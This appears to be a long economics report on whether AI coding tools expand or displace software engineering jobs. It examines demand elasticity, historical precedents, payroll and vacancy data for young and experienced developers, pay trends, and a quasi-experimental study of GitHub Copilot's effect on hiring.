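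Tokens made up only about 2% of the cost of the internal approval tool, and almost all the rest was people's time. At the same elasticity of demand, cheaper coding is therefore more likely to create work for a company's own developers than for a software vendor's.

The model rests on three more assumptions. The first is that wages stay fixed, but if employers compete for engineers, some of the extra demand will raise pay instead of employment. The second is that customers get the whole saving. If a vendor becomes twice as productive and keeps its price the same, customers have no reason to buy more, and the vendor needs half as many engineers. The third assumption, that engineers go on doing all the work, is the hardest to defend.

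### How elastic is the demand for software?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how demand for software responds to its price. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether cheaper production will expand demand enough. According to *The one piece of data that could actually shed light*, a summary of a news story, Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect data on how demand responds to prices across the economy.

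Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident and call demand for software highly price elastic. They note that the amount of software has grown a millionfold and that a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. But people would have wanted more software even if its price had stayed the same, because computers became cheap and the internet created new uses for programs.

The figures in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) have the same problem. US software output, adjusted for inflation, grew by about 9.3% a year, while output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, or about 4.3% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a little over 2, but this ratio isn't a reliable estimate of the elasticity because it treats sales that came from smartphones, online shopping and rising incomes as if falling prices had caused them. The true elasticity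 could therefore be well below 2.

Demand can also grow a lot for other reasons, as it did in the 1990s, when employers hired many more engineers even though each one cost more. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, report that the number of computer scientists and software developers rose by 161% between 1990 and 2000, while computer scientists' median pay rose by 18% after inflation.

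OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate, from descriptions of more than 900 occupations, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy within two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Demand for software developers' output was among the most elastic, on a chart whose scale ends at 1.8. An elasticity of 1.8 would be enough to add jobs if developers' pay made up the whole price of software, but not if it made up half. Richmond calls the estimates rough indicators. They are a language model's informed guesses, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells coding agents.

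Labour economists have studied a related quantity, the percentage by which employers cut the number of computer scientists they hire when pay rises by 1%. Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, concluded that they could not estimate it. They needed a rise in the supply of workers that was unrelated to demand, and immigration didn't qualify because employers sponsor most of the visas and sponsor more when they need more staff. Instead, they tried values from 1.3 to 4.0, which roughly covers earlier estimates of 1.2 to 2.2 for engineers and about 3.0 for scientists with doctorates. Bound (2018), in *Comment on "High-Skilled Immigration and the Rise of STEM Occupations"*, adds that the figure for scientific and technical workers might be quite high.

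A high figure is not necessarily good news for programmers. In the simple model, the response to programmers' pay is the same as the response to the price of software. In practice, employers can also replace programmers with other workers or machines when their pay rises, and Bound and colleagues expect this to account for most of the response. A high figure may therefore mean that programmers are easy to replace, which is bad for them if the replacement is an AI agent.

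### Cloth, compilers and the next price cut

Even a good estimate of past elasticity could mislead, because elasticity tends to change as prices fall. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold, but people's consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed far more workers. Later, productivity kept rising, but customers already had most of the cloth they wanted. The number of US production workers making woven cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of the loss, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

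His explanation is that people have many possible uses for a product, each worth a different amount to them. A price cut makes many new uses worthwhile when the price is high, but few when it is already low. For several common distributions of those values, the elasticity starts above 1 and ends below it as the price falls.

This made-up example applies his reasoning to internal tools. A company has ideas for 1,000 tools, worth $5,000 on average. Their values follow an exponential distribution, so many are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The company builds every tool that is worth more than it costs. The example leaves out upkeep.

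| Cost of a build | Hours per tool | Elasticity at that price | Tools built | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 120 | 2.4 | 91 | 10,900 |
| $2,560 | 25 | 0.5 | 599 | 15,000 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 819 | 8,200 |

The first price cut, from the cost of building the approval tool by hand to the cost of building it with an agent, raises developers' hours by 38%. The next cut nearly halves them. A company could therefore hire more developers during the first years of coding agents and then need fewer as the agents improved, even if what it wanted from software stayed the same.

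Writing software has become cheaper many times. Compilers let people write in languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL instead of in machine instructions, and packaged software let thousands of firms share the cost of one program. Bessen also cites automated testing, cloud computing and open-source code. The number of programming jobs in the United States still grew from almost none around 1950 to millions.

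This history makes it less likely that demand will collapse after one more improvement, but the comparison has limits. Compilers spared programmers some tedious work, but a person still had to write the program. Packaged software reduced the price each customer paid, not the work needed to write the package. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, so much of the hiring might have happened even with the old tools.

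The growth was also uneven. US statistics have long distinguished programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, from software engineers, who handle more of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of programmers has been shrinking and that they earn much less. Earlier tools may have helped the profession as a whole while reducing the kind of work that agents now do best.

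### When someone else does the work

In the earlier case, where productivity doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, the total amount of work rises by 41%. If engineers do less than 71% of that work, there are fewer engineering jobs than before, even though customers have nearly three times as much software. A ward manager using an agent could do the rest, or agents could do it without an engineer.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the simple model predicts more jobs, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. It rose by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and by 0.3 at 8, a change that could be due to chance. AI did about a third of the work either way, but at high elasticities firms grew enough to take on AI and keep their people. The simulation isn't a forecast for software, and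 its exact numbers depend on its setup.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people in other occupations will take over much software work. Promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all hoped that ordinary staff would soon write their own programs, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that this never happened. They think the main barrier is judgement and accountability, not typing code.

That history leaves out spreadsheets, which let office workers write their own small programs. Employment of professional programmers grew anyway, which supports the conclusion drawn from that history better than the history itself does. Agents could break this pattern if they let office workers build and maintain the larger systems that companies now hire engineers for.

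### Beginners and experienced engineers

AI may also replace some engineers while making others more valuable. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that it substitutes for codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, and complements the tacit knowledge that people pick up through experience. Like a new graduate, a coding agent can write a form that rejects a negative price. But it needs someone, such as an engineer with ten years at the company, to tell it that the payroll system overwrites the staff table every Sunday night.

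Senior engineers can also replace juniors more easily than juniors can replace them. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports the economist David Autor's point that experts can do non-expert work, but not the other way around. If an agent does all but two hours of a junior engineer's weekly work, a senior engineer can do the rest.

Imas adds an argument about the number of tasks in a job, using a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In the model, a worker's output is the product of the quality of each task, and quality is proportional to the time spent on the task. Suppose an engineer divides her week equally between specifying, coding, testing and talking to users. If an agent takes over the coding, she has a third more time for each of the other tasks, which multiplies her output by (4/3)³, or 2.37. Her output still rises if the agent's code is only half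 as good as hers.

A junior engineer whose job is nearly all coding has no other tasks to move to. Employers also gain more from automating the last task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because they can do without the worker only when no tasks are left. The senior engineer probably benefits less than the model predicts, since a third more time with users rarely makes the conversations a third better. Her higher output protects her job only if customers want more software.

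This helps explain why a tool that makes beginners much faster at a task can still leave employers with less reason to pay a beginner to do it. Experiments with AI tend to find the largest gains among novices, but *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) estimates that adopting GitHub Copilot led firms to hire about 40% fewer junior software engineers and had no effect on the number of experienced ones they hired.

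Training engineers becomes harder to pay for if agents do the simple coding jobs. Those jobs have traditionally let beginners do useful work while they learned a company's systems. Without them, the company gets less work in return for a beginner's salary, and a rival can hire the engineer once she is trained. Each company then has a reason to leave the training to others. Suppose a region has 1,000 experienced engineers, of whom 30 leave each year and 30 juniors replace them. If companies hire 40% fewer juniors, the region will lose 12 experienced engineers a year once the smaller groups reach seniority.

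A shortage of senior engineers would raise their pay and give companies a stronger reason to train people again, but the shortage would take years to correct. Beginners could also learn by reviewing and testing agents' work from the start, but only if employers set aside time for this, because people who let an agent write their code tend to understand that code less well.

Experience may not protect senior engineers indefinitely either. Agents work better when the team writes down what the code does not show, and doing so codifies knowledge that was tacit.

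### Expansion or displacement?

Bessen expects cheaper software to keep creating jobs for developers in the near future. Output per developer more than doubled between 2003 and 2025 while employment grew, and he doubts that "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would have a different effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the profession is likely to grow, although they expect many individual engineers to have a hard time. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) describes new demand from a company that previously employed no developers.

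Cheaper software raises the demand for engineers only if buyers have plenty of unmet uses for software and the remaining work needs engineers. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states the same two conditions for any occupation. Bessen acknowledges that jobs could fall if people stopped wanting new or improved software, or if software needed no human labour. His comparison with the past is weaker for small tools, because an agent can cut the hours needed to build them by far more than a 50% gain in productivity would.

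On the other side, Bessen quotes a viral blog post by Matt Shumer that describes AI as becoming "a general substitute for cognitive work". Crane and Soto cite *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* among the forecasts of fundamental change within a year or two. Imas is less certain, but he worries that AI could advance faster than the economy creates new jobs, according to *Alex Imas on Why Economists Might Be Getting AI Wrong* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview. OpenAI's report puts software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, but it also warns that automation could eventually overwhelm that demand.

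Shumer's prediction could come true even if demand for software is strong. If agents can decide what to build, check it and keep it running, customers could buy a hundred times as much software without employing another engineer. So far the evidence is against agents doing all of this on large systems, where people still make most of the decisions and do most of the checking, but agents have already taken over some of that work on small systems.

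Slower displacement requires only that engineers' productivity rise faster than buyers increase their software purchases in response. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another way displacement can happen, in which each firm keeps the savings from replacing its workers while all firms share the loss of those workers' spending. But that model covers a whole economy, and engineers' spending alone is unlikely to have much effect on software sales.

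Both sides could be right, but over different periods. Crane and Soto think demand for coding is more likely to be elastic in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. If productivity doubles at once, and the elasticity is 0.5 in the first year but 1.5 after five years, employment in the simple model first falls by 29% and then rises to 41% above its starting level. An engineer who loses her job in the first year may have left the profession before the new jobs appear.

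## What has happened to engineers' jobs, vacancies and pay?

Employment, vacancies and hiring are different measures of the job market for engineers, and they can move in different directions. Employment is the number of people in jobs on a given date, vacancies are the jobs that employers are advertising, and hiring is the number of people who start a job over a period. A company that starts the year with 100 developers, hires five and loses eight ends the year with 97, even if it advertised 20 jobs.

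### Coders of all ages

Crane and Soto used a monthly household survey to track the number of US coders. Because job titles are a poor guide to who writes code, they identified coders using a government database that rates, from 1 to 5, how important programming is in each occupation. They counted everyone in an occupation rated above 2.76 as a coder, which came to about 5.7 million people, or 3.7% of US workers. This cutoff excludes IT managers but includes physicists and some operators of computer-controlled machine tools.

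Software developers, the largest occupation in the group, had no rating. A rating predicted from the official list of their tasks fell below the cutoff, because the list emphasises design and meetings with clients. Crane and Soto included them anyway, after finding that many developers mentioned writing code when describing their work in a census survey.

Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the number of coders grew by almost 5% a year, compared with about 1.3% for private employment as a whole. Since then, the number of coders has grown by about 1% a year.

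Some of this slowdown could come from the industries that employ coders. Technology companies had a difficult 2022 for many reasons, and a struggling company may cut its coders and its accountants alike. To remove such shocks, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry:

expected growth = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

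Here *s* is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and *g* is the growth in the number of other people working there. Suppose 60% of coders work in an industry where the number of other workers falls by 2%, and 40% work in one where it grows by 3%. The expected growth in the number of coders is zero. If the number of coders actually falls by 3%, the whole fall is specific to coders.

| | All industries | Industries where over 10% of staff are coders | Other industries |
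|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in coders before ChatGPT | 4.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Yearly growth since | 1.0% | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −3.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Change after removing industry shocks | −3.2 | −3.6 | −3.0 |

Removing industry shocks reduces the slowdown from 3.9 to 3.2 percentage points a year (95% interval about 2.0 to 4.5). Coders therefore did worse than workers in other occupations in the same industries.

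Employers outside the coder-heavy industries kept adding coders at 1.9% a year, but their industries were expanding anyway. After adjustment for that expansion, growth in coder employment slowed almost as much there as in the coder-heavy industries. The 1.9% growth therefore gives little support to the argument that cheaper coding creates more work for a company's own developers than for a software vendor's.

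The result depends partly on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, roughly half of their estimates lost statistical significance, though nearly all still showed a slowdown. The timing is also unclear. A formal test puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, but the gap between actual and expected employment did not widen markedly until mid-2024.

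Over three years, a slowdown of 3 percentage points a year adds up to about 500,000 fewer coders than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of these people probably found work in other occupations, and some of that work may involve programming.

### What employers report

The US government also surveys employers, which gives more reliable totals for whole industries. Crane and Soto's figures from this survey include everyone in an industry, from programmers to sales staff.

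| Yearly growth in employment | Before Covid | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | about 0% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |

The computer systems design industry includes many of the contractors who used to build internal software for other companies. Its decline is consistent with clients now using agents to make tools they once commissioned, but the industry had also grown unusually fast during the pandemic. Crane and Soto find that employment across the coder-heavy industries is about what their pre-Covid growth would have predicted.

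None of these figures suggests a collapse. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) points out that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021. That is good evidence against mass unemployment, but comparing two years can hide a rise followed by a fall. Software employers were still hiring fast for most of 2022, so some of the increase since 2021 probably came before ChatGPT's release.

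### The youngest workers in exposed jobs

Beginners are a small part of the workforce, so total employment can keep growing while their prospects get much worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in records from ADP, a payroll provider. Their August 2026 revision covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups, from lowest to highest AI exposure, using a language model's ratings of how much of the work AI could affect.

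Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each set of occupations had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed set would now have 890 and the other 1,100. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, but this does not mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs.

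Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a similar ADP sample, estimates that employment across all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed since ChatGPT's release.

The gap for young workers has widened by four percentage points in less than a year, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those were calculated differently, with an adjustment for changes at each firm, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate the trend.

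Most of the gap comes from hiring. Fewer young people got jobs in exposed occupations, but those who already had one mostly kept it. Since 2022, employers have hired at a lower rate and fewer staff have left, in every age group. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so dismissals can't explain why the two groups diverged.

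The exposed occupations include accountants, receptionists and customer service staff as well as developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, the relative fall for the most exposed young workers only changed from 19.3% to 19.0%. The headline result is therefore evidence about office work in general, and would be much the same even if young developers were doing fine.

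### Developers by age

Employment has fallen among young developers since November 2022 and grown among older ones, according to the same payroll source. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which tracks developers separately and was last updated on 21 October 2026, shows a large fall among those aged 22 to 25 and a modest one in the next-youngest groups. A Bloomberg chart of the dashboard's figures shows a fall of more than 20% for the youngest and a rise of more than 20% for those aged 41 to 49.

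Some of the growth in the older age groups may come from developers getting older rather than from hiring. For example, a developer who was 39 in November 2022 has since moved into the group aged 41 to 49. The rise still shows that companies are keeping experienced developers, but it doesn't measure how many new jobs there are for them.

The dashboard also covers young workers across all occupations. In the past year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed. For men of the same age, it fell by 3.1% in the most exposed and grew by 1.1% in the least exposed. The gap grew by 1.8 percentage points for women and 4.2 for men, compared with averages of 5.8 and 5.2 points a year since ChatGPT appeared. The gap may be growing more slowly, although one year is a short period to judge by.

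### How far to trust the payroll figures

Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the job market for young graduates could have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the relative fall for the most exposed young workers halved from 18% to 9%, and the 9% figure was only weakly significant. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the fall shrank from 19% to 6%, and the 6% could be due to chance. But this adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach.

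In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young people fell overall, and AI exposure made less difference. Most developers have degrees, so the fall in young developers' employment may partly reflect a wider fall among young graduates.

The second difficulty is that employment in exposed occupations was already changing in unusual ways before ChatGPT. Many of their workers could work from home, and during the pandemic young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019.

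The ADP sample also has too many large firms, and it includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP throughout. In a national census survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's records for the same period. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Many developers work in those industries, so the sample's makeup probably matters less for conclusions about software than for conclusions about young workers as a whole.

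In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. They also describe their results as correlations, which leaves open how much of the gap is due to AI.

### Advertised jobs

Vacancies have recently risen, however. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US postings for software developers rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while all US postings fell by 7%. Software developers' share of all postings therefore grew by nearly a quarter (1.15 ÷ 0.93 = 1.24).

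Indeed Hiring Lab starts its comparison at the launch of Claude Code, which came late in a long slump. Crane and Soto note that developer postings had fallen by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Indeed's index of these postings (1 February 2020 = 100) was at 66 on 7 February 2025 and still falling. In June 2026, postings for all jobs were roughly back to their pre-pandemic level, but software postings were 27.5% below theirs and would have to rise another 38% to reach it.

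Other occupations with high AI exposure followed the same pattern. Their postings generally fell most between May 2022 and May 2026, but also rebounded most in the last of those four years. Part of the larger rebound could be arithmetic, because the same number of added postings is a bigger percentage gain from a lower base. If postings drop from 100 to 50 and then recover to 60, they have grown by 20%. An occupation whose postings dropped only to 90 would have to reach 108 to grow as fast.

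Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both categories. A separate analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab classed 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026 as senior. If both analyses define "senior" the same way, the additional jobs were about as senior as those companies were already advertising.

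Employers' shift towards experienced workers took longer. Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one point. By early 2026, only 4.5% of software postings were for entry-level jobs, the lowest share of any sector that Indeed Hiring Lab examined.

### Why vacancies can rise while young developers' employment falls

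The simplest reason is that few vacancies are for beginners. If companies advertise 100 software jobs one year, five of them entry-level, and 115 the next, four of them entry-level, vacancies rise by 15% but openings for beginners fall by 20%.

Indeed classifies jobs that need up to one year of experience as entry-level and those that need two to four years as mid-level, so a 25-year-old developer with some experience may well be looking at mid-level postings. The large fall in the mid-level share since 2019 may therefore have hurt people in their early twenties more than the small fall in the entry-level share.

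The number of young workers can also fall without dismissals, because everyone soon ages out of the group. A company with 100 developers at each age from 22 to 25 has to hire 100 graduates aged 22 every year to replace those who turn 26. If it starts hiring 80 a year instead, the group will shrink from 400 to 320 after four years, a fall of 20%. Over the same period, the company could increase the number of senior jobs it advertises every year. Actual careers are less regular, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring had changed, while the rate at which young workers aged out of the group had barely changed.

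A vacancy also doesn't always mean an extra job. If a bank hires a senior engineer from a rival and the rival advertises for a replacement, the two advertisements could add only one job, or none if the bank was also replacing someone. Employers may also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI encourages this by making postings easier to write.

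Finally, the two sets of figures cover different periods and employers. The payroll comparison starts in November 2022, so it includes most of the collapse in postings, while Indeed's 15% rise is measured from February 2025. ADP's sample also leaves out companies founded after January 2021, whereas new companies can advertise on Indeed. If new companies are creating many of the openings, the vacancies could be turning into jobs that are missing from the payroll data.

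### Pay

Pay has changed less than hiring. Lemire puts the average salary of US software developers at about $148,000 in 2025, slightly higher than in 2021, and reports that pay at the 90th percentile also rose. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022.

Average pay is a weak test of demand for engineers, because it can rise when companies stop hiring juniors. Suppose a company has 90 experienced developers who earn $150,000 each and ten juniors who earn $90,000 each. The average is $144,000. If three juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $145,700, although nobody has had a raise.

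Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced this problem by separating workers who stayed at the same firm from new hires. Among those who stayed, inflation-adjusted base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment and was not specific to young workers. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship to exposure.

Software developers were a slight exception. After ChatGPT appeared, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference shrank towards mid-2026. Lower demand for beginners would not normally raise their pay, so a more likely explanation is that companies cut back most on their lowest-paid junior jobs, which raised the average for those that remained. A shortage of young applicants could also raise pay while reducing hiring.

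These records cover only base salary. Bonuses and company shares can be a large part of an engineer's income, and employers can reduce them more easily than salaries. Total pay may therefore have changed more than base salary. If salaries are slow to adjust, employers that want fewer beginners will cut hiring before they cut pay, and beginners' pay could still fall later.

### Other countries

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found differences between younger and older workers in Denmark similar to those in the American payroll figures. The Danish changes were unrelated to whether a worker's employer encouraged the use of AI, which bears on whether AI caused them.

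The recent recovery in vacancies extends beyond the United States. Indeed Hiring Lab compared six large economies from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that software's share of postings had risen in all but Germany and France. The rise was more consistent in English-speaking countries. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that earlier adoption of AI agents may explain the difference, but many technology companies also have their hubs in those countries. Software's share can also rise because other postings fall, so the increase doesn't prove that more software jobs were available.

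## How much of the change in hiring is due to AI?

Software hiring began to fall in early 2022, when few companies had any AI coding tools, so AI can hardly explain the start of the slump. It may explain some of the later decline. According to the strongest study so far, GitHub Copilot accounts for between a tenth and half of the fall in technical hiring at large firms by 2024, depending on the assumptions.

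### Interest rates, over-hiring, remote work and offshoring

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to fund projects that take years to pay off, as many software projects do. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet) reports that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell steeply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations. These industries are sensitive to borrowing costs, so an effect of interest rates could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Postings in exposed occupations also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

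The losses among young workers also came very early. The first "Canaries" study found a fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers, but almost half of it had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its business version of ChatGPT that August. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI and might prefer to hear that AI is not to blame, but these dates are easy to check.

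Unemployment records support the same conclusion. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In exposed occupations, the risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's release. They initially estimated a large effect of AI exposure after the release, but it disappeared once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

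Insurance claims leave out graduates who never got a first job, so the researchers also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the gap opened before ChatGPT's release. The national pattern does not hold in a few states, including California and Washington, where the risk of unemployment in computer and mathematical jobs rose after the release.

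If interest rates were the whole explanation, hiring should have fallen from 2022 for accountants as well as programmers, which fits the early data. But interest rates don't easily explain why the gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI would still be widening in 2026, four years after the first rate rise. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that when the "Canaries" researchers controlled for such influences, they found no notable fall among young workers until 2024. By then AI models were much better and more companies used them.

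Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and then corrected the mistake. If so, the firms that grew fastest should have cut hiring most, and they did. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5% of technical staff to 3.0% during 2021, then began falling in March 2022. Before Copilot's business version existed, firms that later bought it had both a bigger rise and a bigger drop in hiring. But a correction should end near the old level, and the relative employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen well below its pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a fall among these workers when they excluded technology firms.

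Remote work could have hurt beginners in particular, because it is harder to learn from colleagues at a distance. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in remote-friendly occupations shifted towards experienced people after the pandemic. If remote work were the cause, the same shift should appear in every remote-friendly job, whether or not AI can do the work. "Canaries" still found the fall after excluding jobs that people can do remotely, but that test presumably removed most developers, so it is weak evidence about software. Remote work also doesn't explain why postings for developers of all levels fell by more than half.

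If companies were offshoring, jobs would fall at home and rise abroad. In 2021 and 2022, about 58% of the firms in the Copilot study had technical staff in India. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot moved hiring there. They estimate a 6% fall in India and a 3% fall at home, but the standard error for India is about 19 percentage points, so hiring there could have risen or fallen substantially. The test also can't rule out that companies were moving jobs abroad for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

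All of these explanations could be partly right. To separate the effect of AI from the others, researchers need to compare firms that faced the same interest rates and the same aftermath of the pandemic but got AI at different times.

### Contract reviews and the arrival of Copilot

Comparing firms that bought Copilot with firms that did not can be badly misleading. In that comparison, buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% after November 2022 relative to other firms, but their technical headcount rose by 6.7%, so the same firms could be used to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them. Both figures largely reflect the buyers' hiring boom in 2021.

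Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews instead. Large companies that store their code on GitHub meet its sales staff at scheduled times to review the contract. These reviews bring together the legal, security and purchasing staff who must approve a new tool. When GitHub launched the business version of Copilot in January 2023, some customers had a review due within weeks, while others had to wait many months. The schedules predated the product, so the timing of a firm's review did not depend on how much it wanted AI.

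The study follows 5,414 firms, which employ 38% of US programmers, from January 2021 to June 2025. Its hiring data come mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Before a review, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month. The rate jumped in the month of the review, and a year later reviewed firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review.

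One year after a review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower than at firms that had not yet had theirs. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 14%, so the result only just excludes zero. Most reviews did not change whether a firm had Copilot, so the effect on firms that a review did move to adopt must be larger. In natural logarithms, the calculation is

−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41,

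which is a fall of about 34%. A version using quarterly data gives 29%, with an interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore better than the evidence on how much Copilot reduced it at the firms that adopted.

Firms advertised 14% fewer technical jobs after a review, but the jobs stayed open no longer than before, so firms evidently wanted fewer people rather than having more trouble finding them. Departures did not rise detectably. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring therefore means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of its technical staff, which would hardly show up in a year's headcount.

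Hiring fell in junior roles that were coding-heavy, but it did not clearly fall in junior roles as a whole or in coding-heavy roles as a whole. The researchers used a language model to estimate from job descriptions how much of each role was coding, which ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. The estimated fall of roughly 40% in hiring of junior software engineers applies to firms that adopted because of a review. For experienced software engineers at those firms, the estimate was a 15% fall, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero but is consistent with a moderate decline.

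Firms also became choosier about experienced engineers. After a review, the experienced engineers they hired had finished their bachelor's degrees 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a graduate degree was 4.7 percentage points higher. Outside hires fell by 13%, while firms filled about as many of these jobs internally as before.

### Could something else explain the result?

The estimated effect of Copilot is sound only if several things are true:

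- Firms with early and late reviews would otherwise have had the same hiring trends.
- Firms did not change their hiring because a review was approaching.
- A review never caused a firm to adopt Copilot later than it would have otherwise.
- A review affected hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot.

Firms with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales staff pursued the biggest customers at the start of the year. The early firms were otherwise similar to the rest, and allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

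The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. A firm might set its yearly hiring budget around the time of the review, or buy several AI products at once. To check for a budget effect, the researchers ran a placebo test on reviews from before Copilot's launch and found no effect on technical hiring. But the test covers only two quarters after each review, and the fall in hiring after the launch appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters, so the test could have missed a budget cut that took as long to affect hiring.

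The second placebo test, which uses accountants, is more convincing. Almost all of these firms employ accountants, whose jobs are exposed to general AI tools and to white-collar hiring freezes, but Copilot does not do their work. Hiring of accountants did not fall after a review. Copilot is a much more likely cause of the whole pattern than a budget cut, which would have had to spare accountants, experienced engineers and technical staff who do little coding, and fall almost entirely on junior coders.

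Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The firms in the study are unusually old and large, with an average age of 47 years and more than 8,000 employees. Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions during the study period, so the results may not apply to coding agents. The study also cannot separate hiring that firms cut because Copilot saved work from hiring they cut because managers expected it to.

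### How much of the fall did Copilot cause?

Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the average firm in the study fell 29%, from 55.3 hires a quarter to 39.2. The share of that fall due to Copilot depends on how widely its estimated effect applies.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that a review moved to adopt were affected | 3.0 | 19% |
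| Every adopter was affected as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

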